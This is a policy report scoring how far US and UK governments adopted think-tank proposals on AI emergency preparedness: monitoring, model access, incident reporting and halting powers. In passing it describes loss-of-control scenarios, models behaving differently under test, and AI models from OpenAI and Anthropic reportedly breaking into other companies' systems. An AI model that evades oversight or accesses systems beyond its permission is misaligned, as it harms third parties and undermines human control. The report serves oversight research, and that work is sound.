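# Which AI emergency preparedness proposals the US and UK governments adopted, 2023 to 2026

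## What the think tanks proposed and how adoption is scored

AI emergency preparedness is the work a government does in advance to detect a sudden, serious threat from an AI system and respond in time. Officials already plan this way for pandemics, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks, even though nobody knows what form they will take or when they will happen. From 2023 on, researchers and campaigners in the United States and the United Kingdom published proposals for extending such planning to AI. These ranged from a telephone line with trained staff to letting a president shut down a whole industry for months. By December 2026, the two governments had acted on some of the proposals, withdrawn at least one measure already in force, and taken no action on many others.

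*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers a foreign power's theft of a powerful model, the use of a freely available model to make biological weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control, the least familiar of these emergencies, is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI system. The paper is limited to time-sensitive threats to national security, so it excludes slower harms such as lost jobs or biased decisions.

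Wasil and colleagues drew on preparedness in other fields to describe a chain of detection, escalation and response. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency asks which realistic hazards would be hardest to manage, what damage they would do and what the country would need to cope, then looks for gaps. After COVID-19, the US set up an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to spot biological threats, keep plans ready and inform the president. Nuclear regulators post resident inspectors at power plants. In the chain Wasil and colleagues describe, a government has to receive the information, an official has to recognise it as dangerous and pass it upward, and somebody with authority has to be able to act on it. Escalation can fail, for example, when a junior official hears something alarming about a model and does not know whom to tell, or tells a superior who cannot see why a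 model's skill at AI research should be a security matter.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2025

The earliest of the main documents is *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), published in August 2023 as the UK government prepared to host a global summit on AI safety. It was a joint briefing by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent think tank concerned with extreme risks. The briefing warned UK policymakers that the country was poorly prepared. It recommended that developers report more about their models to regulators, that somebody systematically collect and circulate analyses of AI incidents, and that red lines in critical infrastructure keep autonomous agents from running the power supply or the nuclear deterrent. It asked government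 only to "explore" options for licensing, registration and liability. The briefing covers AI risk in general, and a fair amount of it, such as the material on watermarks and privacy-preserving training, has little to do with emergencies. CLTR later made more specific proposals, for incident reporting in 2024 and emergency powers in 2025.

Two American documents of early 2024 went much further, and neither came from a conventional think tank. In November 2022 the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person company according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, to report on the risks of AI. The resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), proposed an AI Observatory to watch the field, mandatory interim safeguards for developers, a framework of warning signs, contingency plans and, eventually, a new regulator with the power to license AI development.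 It also briefly proposed emergency powers for use against fast-moving incidents that could do irreversible harm to national security. Its executive summary lists these powers as one possible part of a liability law. The plan carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department.

In March 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, spelled out the powers in the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill for legislators to borrow from. The introduction ties the bill to the licensing and liability part of Gladstone's plan. The center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its mission as directly convincing Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. The center has since closed, as *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains.

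*RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the bill section by section. Developers of systems that a new agency rated "high-concern" would have needed separate permits for hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and for deployment. Under Section 16, the president could have declared an emergency for up to a year, or longer with the consent of Congress. The declaration would have allowed suspending permits, seizing weights, limiting access to hardware or imposing a general moratorium, and a catch-all clause would have allowed other steps against an imminent major security risk. Ignoring an emergency order would have been a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

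Critics and supporters disagreed about what the text allowed. Neil Chilson, in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, wrote that the agency's administrator could shut down the entire frontier industry for six months without asking the president, and called the powers dictatorial. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, answered that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Under that limit, an appointed official could still act alone for two months. thezvi dislikes states of emergency on principle but defended the section, arguing that a president has to be able to stop a dangerous AI project somehow, and that doing it without written authority, under some other name, would be worse.

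When Chilson wrote, the bill had no sponsor in Congress. The Center for AI Policy followed with a much smaller proposal in July 2024. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) opens by acknowledging a difficult legislative environment and concentrates on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, written partly by people at Georgetown University and the research group Convergence Analysis, came out in the same month. It works from three scenarios. In the first, a company uses a new model to automate its own AI research. The previous model made that research two to three times as fast, and early estimates for the new one are ten times. Safety staff ask to slow down, but the leadership refuses because it fears less careful rivals. Within days or months, the model has advanced beyond what the people overseeing it can check. In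 the second scenario, a foreign actor, probably with an insider's help, steals the weights of a similar model. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people develop biological weapons. Within a few months somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and nobody can take the weights back.

Wasil and colleagues used these scenarios to look for gaps in what the government could see and do. The scenarios are not evidence of how likely such events are, and were not offered as such; Wasil and colleagues called the details of their own takeover story quite unlikely. One gap was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke without Congress. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results, but a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal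 test had no duty to tell anyone.

Their ten recommendations are concrete by the standards of this literature. Officials would interview staff at the leading developers regularly, perhaps monthly at the top three to five. Auditors would work inside the companies, people who could recognise an AI emergency would staff a hotline, and a dedicated office would write plans and run drills. In the loss-of-control scenario, the authors want the government to halt development of the dangerous system within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, but none of the ten recommendations would create a legal power to order that.

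A year later, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, published a report specifically on loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The escalation problem of 2024 therefore remained in July 2025, with the added difficulty that models may behave differently under test than in use. The report's summary lists twelve recommendations. Governments should agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, consider making companies report risks and incidents, and give employees safe channels for disclosure. Four of the twelve are addressed to developers,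 researchers or unnamed "stakeholders", so no government could adopt them. None of the twelve would give governments the power to order a halt.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, the last of the main documents, was written by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, and published in November 2025. The political setting had changed by then, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, put innovation first. The paper presented many of its proposals as ways to carry out that plan. It asked Congress to give $59.2 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which was then getting between $10 million and $20 million. It proposed an interagency working group on AI and national security, modeled on the Cyber Response Group, a body of senior officials that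 has met regularly since 2016, not only during crises. It also called for policy playbooks, joint exercises with companies, a whistleblower law and a procedure for learning from incidents.

Egan and colleagues wanted officials to plan for mandatory information sharing and testing, to use if voluntary sharing broke down. They had little sympathy for stopping development outright. More than 1,000 technology leaders had called in early 2023 for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, but Egan and colleagues thought a halt at that point would have deprived the country of transformative breakthroughs.

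### Five functions, and what "narrow" and "sweeping" mean

The proposals overlap, so this report sorts them by function. Monitoring means the government routinely keeps track of models before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting means a company tells a public body that a harmful or dangerous event has happened. Early warning means recognising that a model has become dangerously capable and alerting those who must respond. Coordination means deciding in advance which agency does what. Halting authority is a legal power to order a company to stop training, releasing or running a model.

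| Function | What the authors asked for |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring | More model reporting to regulators (Janjeva and colleagues); an AI Observatory (Harris and colleagues); staff interviews and auditors inside companies (Wasil and colleagues); tracking of computing resources (Somani and colleagues); a better-funded CAISI, with mandatory testing in reserve (Egan and colleagues) |
| Incident reporting | Systematic incident analysis (Janjeva and colleagues); mandatory reporting, for governments to consider (Somani and colleagues); review after incidents (Egan and colleagues) |
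| Early warning | A framework of warning signs (Harris and colleagues); expert hotlines and "red lines" (Wasil and colleagues); shared detection criteria (Somani and colleagues); whistleblower protection (Egan and colleagues) |
| Coordination | A task force and contingency plans (Harris and colleagues); a preparedness office and drills (Wasil and colleagues); a working group, playbooks and exercises (Egan and colleagues) |
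| Halting authority | Licensing, for government to explore (Janjeva and colleagues); licensing and emergency powers (Harris and colleagues); permits, seizure and a moratorium (Center for AI Policy) |

The table omits the think tanks' proposals on security for model weights, export controls, liability rules and international treaties. These all matter to emergencies, but each is a large subject with its own history.

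It is a common view that governments took up the narrow measures and left the sweeping ones. Nobody can check that until the two words have fixed meanings, because otherwise "narrow" easily becomes a name for whatever passed. Four questions will do the job:

- **How many firms does it cover?** A narrow measure applies only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and there are only a handful of those. A sweeping one also reaches chip owners, cloud providers or business at large.
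- **What triggers it?** For a narrow measure it is a fixed date or an event defined in advance. For a sweeping one it is an official's judgement that there is danger.
- **How much discretion do officials have?** Either the text lists what they may demand, or they may do what they think necessary.
- **Can it stop a product?** A narrow measure cannot keep a model off the market or take it down.

A proposal is narrow or sweeping if at least three of its four answers fall on that side, and mixed if they split two-two. Regular interviews at the top three to five developers are narrow on all four. The Center for AI Policy's emergency powers are sweeping on all four, since they would have covered hardware as well as developers, depended on a declaration, included a catch-all provision and allowed a moratorium. The mandatory testing that Egan and colleagues would keep in reserve is mixed. It would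 cover few firms and depend on defined dangerous capabilities, but officials would have to judge whether safeguards were adequate, and a developer that failed could not deploy.

Discretion is the hardest of the four to judge from a proposal's text. The numerical licensing thresholds in Gladstone's plan, for instance, were only examples, according to a reply from Gladstone's side to *On the Gladstone Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reply explains that the plan would leave the regulator fairly broad flexibility because the field changes so quickly. Such a licensing rule could cover five firms one year and fifty the next without a new law.

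By this count, a measure is not sweeping just because it can stop a product. A power to halt one model would still be narrow if it applied to a few developers, had its trigger written into the law and came with a short list of permitted orders. A bill pending in July 2026 takes a step towards such a power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an emergency order that can follow when an independent verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk and refers the model to the responsible secretary within 72 hours.

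### The adoption score

A proposal counts as adopted when a government did the thing proposed, whoever gave it the idea. The adoption score is the proposal's status on a stated date:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Binding in statute | A legislature has passed it and it is in force |
| Binding by executive action | A president, minister or agency has imposed it under existing powers |
| Voluntary | Government runs or backs the arrangement, and companies may decline |
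| Pending | A bill is before a legislature, or a formal government promise still stands |
| Rejected | A legislature has voted it down, or an executive has vetoed it |
| Revoked | It was in force and no longer is |
| No action | None of the above |

American states legislate on AI too, so each score has to name the government it applies to. According to Egan and colleagues, some states already had AI-specific whistleblower protections in law in November 2025, while a bipartisan bill from May was still pending in Congress. One law can also raise the score of some proposals and lower that of others. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would preempt (override) state AI laws. Passing such a bill would put some proposals into federal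 statute while overriding state laws that had adopted others.

A single status per proposal is therefore not enough, and each score needs a date and a note of what the government left out. The reporting duty in Biden's order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so a tally would have counted monitoring as a success in 2024 and a failure in 2025. Dilution is harder to detect than repeal. A government can take up a proposal but omit the part that made it binding, and whether that counts as adoption depends on what was originally proposed.

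For example, in the full-strength version of government access to models before release, official testers would examine a frontier model before the public could use it, and the company would have to let them.

| Country and date | Score | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, end of 2024 | Voluntary | OpenAI and Anthropic had signed access agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| US, November 2025 | Voluntary | The separate reporting duty had gone; the institute had become CAISI |
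| US, June 2026 | Voluntary | More companies had joined, and an executive order called for a framework |
| UK, July 2024 | Voluntary | The AI Safety Institute was building up teams to test models |
| UK, January 2025 | Voluntary; statute pending | The government had promised the institute a legal basis |
| UK, November 2025 | Voluntary; statute pending | OpenAI and Anthropic were giving early access routinely |

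The US scores never change, but they leave out a good deal of what happened. Biden's order required companies to report test results but not to run tests, and Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that sharing the models themselves was voluntary. The government still had access to some models after the order ended, but that access was patchy. Egan and colleagues found that the documents Google and xAI had published with their latest models did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government, although xAI had signed an agreement. They also cited a report that, because of possible liability, lawyers had advised one developer against cooperating with official tests for weapons risks.

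Google, Microsoft and xAI then joined CAISI's early-access programme in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*. On June 2 Trump signed an order that Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The order should not raise the score to "binding by executive action", because it binds only the agencies, which must set up a voluntary framework for access.

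In Britain the AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, likewise depended on what companies chose to share. The government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator with licensing powers. Calling this "pending" is generous, because such a law could do no more than give the institute a legal existence and a budget, which would leave access voluntary.

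### Where scoring misleads

A good score does not show that a think tank had any influence. Janjeva and colleagues called for more model reporting in August 2023, and the US government ordered it that October, but they had been writing for the British government. Conversely, the State Department paid for Gladstone's plan, but commissioning a plan does not count as adopting it. Showing influence requires separate evidence, such as an official naming the source or a law borrowing its text.

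Vague proposals are also easier to satisfy. Somani and colleagues want governments to enhance awareness and information sharing among all stakeholders, and almost any conference would do that. By contrast, Congress either appropriates the $59.2 million for CAISI or does not. If narrow proposals also tend to be vague, they will look more successful than they were. Scoring only the parts that a government could visibly fail to do would correct for this.

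The choice of proposals matters most. Without Gladstone and the Center for AI Policy, there are hardly any sweeping American proposals to compare with the rest, while including every ambitious plan from a campaign group would make sweeping measures look hopeless. The proposers also did not choose their requests at random. The Trump administration had already directed the Department of Homeland Security to create a centre for sharing information about AI security threats when Egan and colleagues proposed letting AI companies join, so most of their proposal was already government policy. Within months of publishing its model bill, the Center for AI Policy turned to a shorter list with the state of Congress in mind. If narrow proposals did better, part of the reason may be that their proposers chose them for their chances of adoption.

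## Monitoring of frontier models before release

Monitoring is the first step in the chain Wasil and colleagues described, because officials cannot recognise a danger or alert others to it if they have never heard of it. In 2023 the US government ordered companies to report on their models. From 2024 it also signed agreements with willing companies for access to their models. In June 2026 it began setting up a voluntary review centred on the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service. Britain has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation throughout.

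### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster.

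The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that works across many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Nobody can tell from a company's plans whether a model will meet this definition, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though no real cluster sustains its maximum speed.

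Developers above the line had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

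The Commerce Department wanted red-team results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy or spread itself. The last of these was the closest the reporting requirement came to covering loss of control.

Biden based this monitoring on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand reports and inspect records, including for studies of whether American industry can supply the national defence. Commerce therefore had to justify monitoring dangerous models as a way to assess the defence industry. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that makers of military equipment increasingly used AI, so the government needed to know which firms were building the models and how reliable and well protected those models were. It presented even the questions about bioweapons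 and self-replication as a way to find out whether the defence industry needed investment.

On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. The draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and covered clusters of the size named in the order if their networking ran at 300 gigabits per second or faster, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). A company that fell below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

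The Commerce Department took comments on the proposed rule until October 11. The rule was still not final in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the quarterly reporting system, which would have made monitoring routine, never started.

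The revocation ended the duty to report that day, along with the instruction on which the Commerce rule depended. It did not change the Defense Production Act, and the government still had the information companies had given it in the survey. The new testing institute at Commerce and the agreements it had signed also remained in place.

Biden's reporting duty was narrow by the four questions in the previous section, but it was still revoked. It had numerical triggers, it listed what companies must report (with a catch-all at the end), and it could not keep a product off the market. It also covered owners of computing clusters as well as developers, which made it broader.

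### Two institutes that may ask but not compel

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute, which grew out of a taskforce set up earlier that year, was created to test advanced models, do safety research and share its findings. The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate.

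Both therefore needed the companies' consent. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after launch, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements went further than Biden's duty in one respect, because officials could examine a model themselves instead of reading the company's account of it. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers.

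When the two governments renamed their AI institutes in 2025, they also changed what the institutes looked for. In February British ministers said that AISI would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing and had it focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also had CAISI assess foreign models. Neither institute gained the power to require developers to provide models.

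Under agreements made in May 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI leads evaluations of the capabilities and security of early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The agreements brought the number of companies working with CAISI to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta.

If a company refuses, neither institute can do much before release. After release, an institute can test the model as any customer could, or download it if the weights are public, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These tests still yield useful findings, but by then the model is already in use. The institute also lacks the help a cooperative developer can give, such as a version of the model without safeguards or access to staff who know where it behaves oddly.

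### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, took the next step with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Participation is voluntary under the new order, whereas Biden's required companies to report, and it covers fewer kinds of danger. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the change a full circle, completed in 17 months, but the order's text does not support that description.

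Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build two things, including a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the section doesn't mention CAISI, which already had the access agreements.

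The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of letting operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early. (The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which belongs with early warning.)

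The 30-day period in the order ends when the trusted partners get the model, although many summaries, including those by the education technology association EDUCAUSE and by *Fortune*, describe it as a review before public release. The order does not set how long the partners have the model before everyone else, so officials might have it more than 30 days before the public does. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered two days would still be within the terms.

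A larger limit is that the benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that resisted its developers' control, would not be "covered" unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, in the sense of keeping models in line with human values, to AI security. This narrows monitoring for loss of control, although the benchmark might still pick up some of the relevant models, because hacking skill would be useful to a model that had escaped control.

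Replacing a computing threshold with a capability benchmark lets the government catch a dangerous model that took little computing power to train and leave alone a large one that is harmless. But a benchmark requires a model to test, whereas a company knows before training begins whether it will pass 10^26 operations, which is why Commerce could ask for plans six months ahead. The law firm Ropes & Gray also warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that with classified criteria, developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Developers' right to ask the government about a model partly resolves their uncertainty about whether it qualifies.

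Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section as the legal basis for a licence, but the order's general provisions expressly preserve their powers under other laws. In June the government used one of those powers, export controls, to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

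### Who shortened the window

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. BGR's comparison of the two texts is the most detailed account of what changed. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases. The law firm Pillsbury also says the order was reportedly edited in response to industry concerns.

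The other difference BGR found notable was that the signed version required the agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, while the draft had them consult the director directly. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry. He said that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

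Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft already ruled out licensing, so lobbying in those last days did not turn a compulsory scheme into a voluntary one. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Published accounts do not identify who removed the idea of compulsory approval before May 21. Good evidence links industry pressure to the length of the window.

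### The framework nobody has published

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also declined to release the framework itself, which is not classified, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

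The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to discuss it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) described the document discussed there as the current draft and found it unclear whether the text was finished, which does not quite fit the official's statement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

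The framework's text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and does not appear to have come out since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies have joined, what access they give or what happens when a test goes badly. The government did produce a framework, as the order required, but it is hard to score because outsiders cannot check whether it contains anything a think tank asked for.

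The government did get some early access to models that summer. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Both cases came before the framework was finished, so the companies were willing to cooperate without it.

### The White House Accord

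In July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own models. On September 29 Trump gathered technology executives at the White House and published a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft, which had joined CAISI's programme in May, did not.

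The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only a start. Under the Accord, independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

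This covers control problems, which the June order left out. A model that gets into systems its developers never meant it to access is a control problem, whether or not the NSA rates its hacking ability highly. An outside auditor is also close to what Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024, though they wanted auditors to work inside the companies as part of the government's own preparations.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the signatories met the president's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had announced in October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January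 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but harder to verify the audit itself, because the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the dated commitments includes giving the government a copy of the auditors' findings. If monitoring means that the government can see what is going on, the Accord provides it only to the extent that companies or auditors decide to share information.

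Further US measures may follow. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about the government's role. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess AI risk in three areas, including "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

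### Is voluntary access good enough?

The best-documented advantage of the institute's agreements with developers is speed. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a rule after Biden's order, and the order was revoked before the rule took effect. In roughly the same time, the new institute was founded and signed agreements with two leading developers, and those agreements outlasted the change of president. They needed no act of Congress, and an administration hostile to regulation had little reason to end them.

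Supporters also expect cooperation to produce better information. A developer that chooses to take part can bring an unfinished model and help testers draw out its full capabilities, while one that is compelled has reason to hand over the minimum and involve its lawyers. This is plausible, but no public comparison exists because the companies' reports under the 2024 survey and most details of the testing are confidential.

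The case for secrecy is mixed. Companies are reluctant to show unreleased models to officials who might leak them, and the June order promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property. Publishing the exact cyber tests might help a developer train a model to pass them, or show an attacker what the government worries about. But these concerns do not explain withholding the unclassified framework. The Congressional Research Service also notes that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a target for malicious actors.

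One concern is that careful companies will take part, while a company will be most tempted to stay away when it is racing a rival or has already seen something embarrassing in its own tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June scheme could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the order an important step but said that the government must be able "to block the release" of unacceptably dangerous systems, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That would require a power beyond monitoring, because a government could have a legal right to examine every model without the right to block any of them.

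Egan and colleagues reported legal advice against cooperating with weapons tests, which is some evidence for the worry. But more companies had joined by May 2026, and none is publicly known to have refused access under the June order, although a refusal might not become public because the framework is unpublished. It is also unclear how freely companies were choosing by then. After Anthropic's models had come off the market, other developers may have had a reason to cooperate simply to avoid the same outcome. Ropes & Gray expected milder pressure of the same kind, with the voluntary terms becoming a standard that companies ignore at some risk to their reputation.

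The June order also has a weakness in its timing, because it counts its 30 days back from a planned release. The model in the first scenario of Wasil and colleagues, which a company uses internally for its own AI research, might never have a release date. Its developer could still ask the government to assess it, but nothing in the scheme would prompt the developer to ask. Biden's duty, though flawed, covered both current and planned training, so officials would at least have known that the model existed. The Accord comes closer to covering such a model, since its controls concern what models do, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. The July break-ins happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, which shows that outsiders can be harmed before a release.

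Congress could make testing compulsory. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service cited the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the draft Great American AI Act, which outlines security testing for frontier models.

### Scores

The dates in the table are those of the latest evidence for each score.

| Country | Measure | Score | Limits |
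| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Revoked (January 2025) | Binding by executive action until then; companies had to report tests but not run them |
| US | Commerce's quarterly reporting rule | No action | Proposed in September 2024; never took effect |
| US | Access agreements with CAISI | Voluntary (May 2026) | Five companies; CAISI cannot compel access |
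| US | Benchmarking and 30-day access under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary (June 2026) | Binds agencies only; covers cyber ability only |
| US | Framework for evaluating models | Voluntary (August 2026) | Text unpublished |
| US | White House Accord | Voluntary (December 2026) | First deadlines fall on December 31; no promise to show audits to the government |
| US | Compulsory testing before release | Pending (July 2026) | A bill for certain models |
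| UK | Access for AISI | Voluntary (November 2025) | AISI cannot compel access |
| UK | Statutory basis for AISI | Pending (promised January 2025) | Would not by itself make access compulsory |
| UK | Compulsory reporting by developers | No action | Janjeva and colleagues had asked for more reporting in 2023 |

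## Incident reporting by AI companies

A government that tests a model before release still needs to know what goes wrong afterwards, and inside the company in the meantime. It can learn this from the company's incident reports. In the United States, the states have acted first. California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026 and New York's begins in January 2027, while the federal versions are still bills. The main British proposal, from June 2024, did not include a duty on companies among its immediate steps.

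### CLTR's proposal of June 2024

The think tank CLTR published its incident reporting proposal a few weeks before a general election. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it is weak evidence about frontier models, but it shows that the press was doing a job that public authorities do in aviation and medicine. Shaffer Shane wanted the government to use incident reports to see how AI was failing in practice, coordinate the response to major incidents, and spot early signs of larger harms.

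The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, had no central, up-to-date picture of four kinds of incident:

- failures of highly capable general models, including "misaligned agents", which pursue aims their developers did not intend;
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits or misgrading exams;
- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons;
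- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves.

Some regulators would collect reports, but Shaffer Shane thought these were unlikely to capture new kinds of harm from frontier AI. In Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean said the proposal made sense because investors crave certainty.

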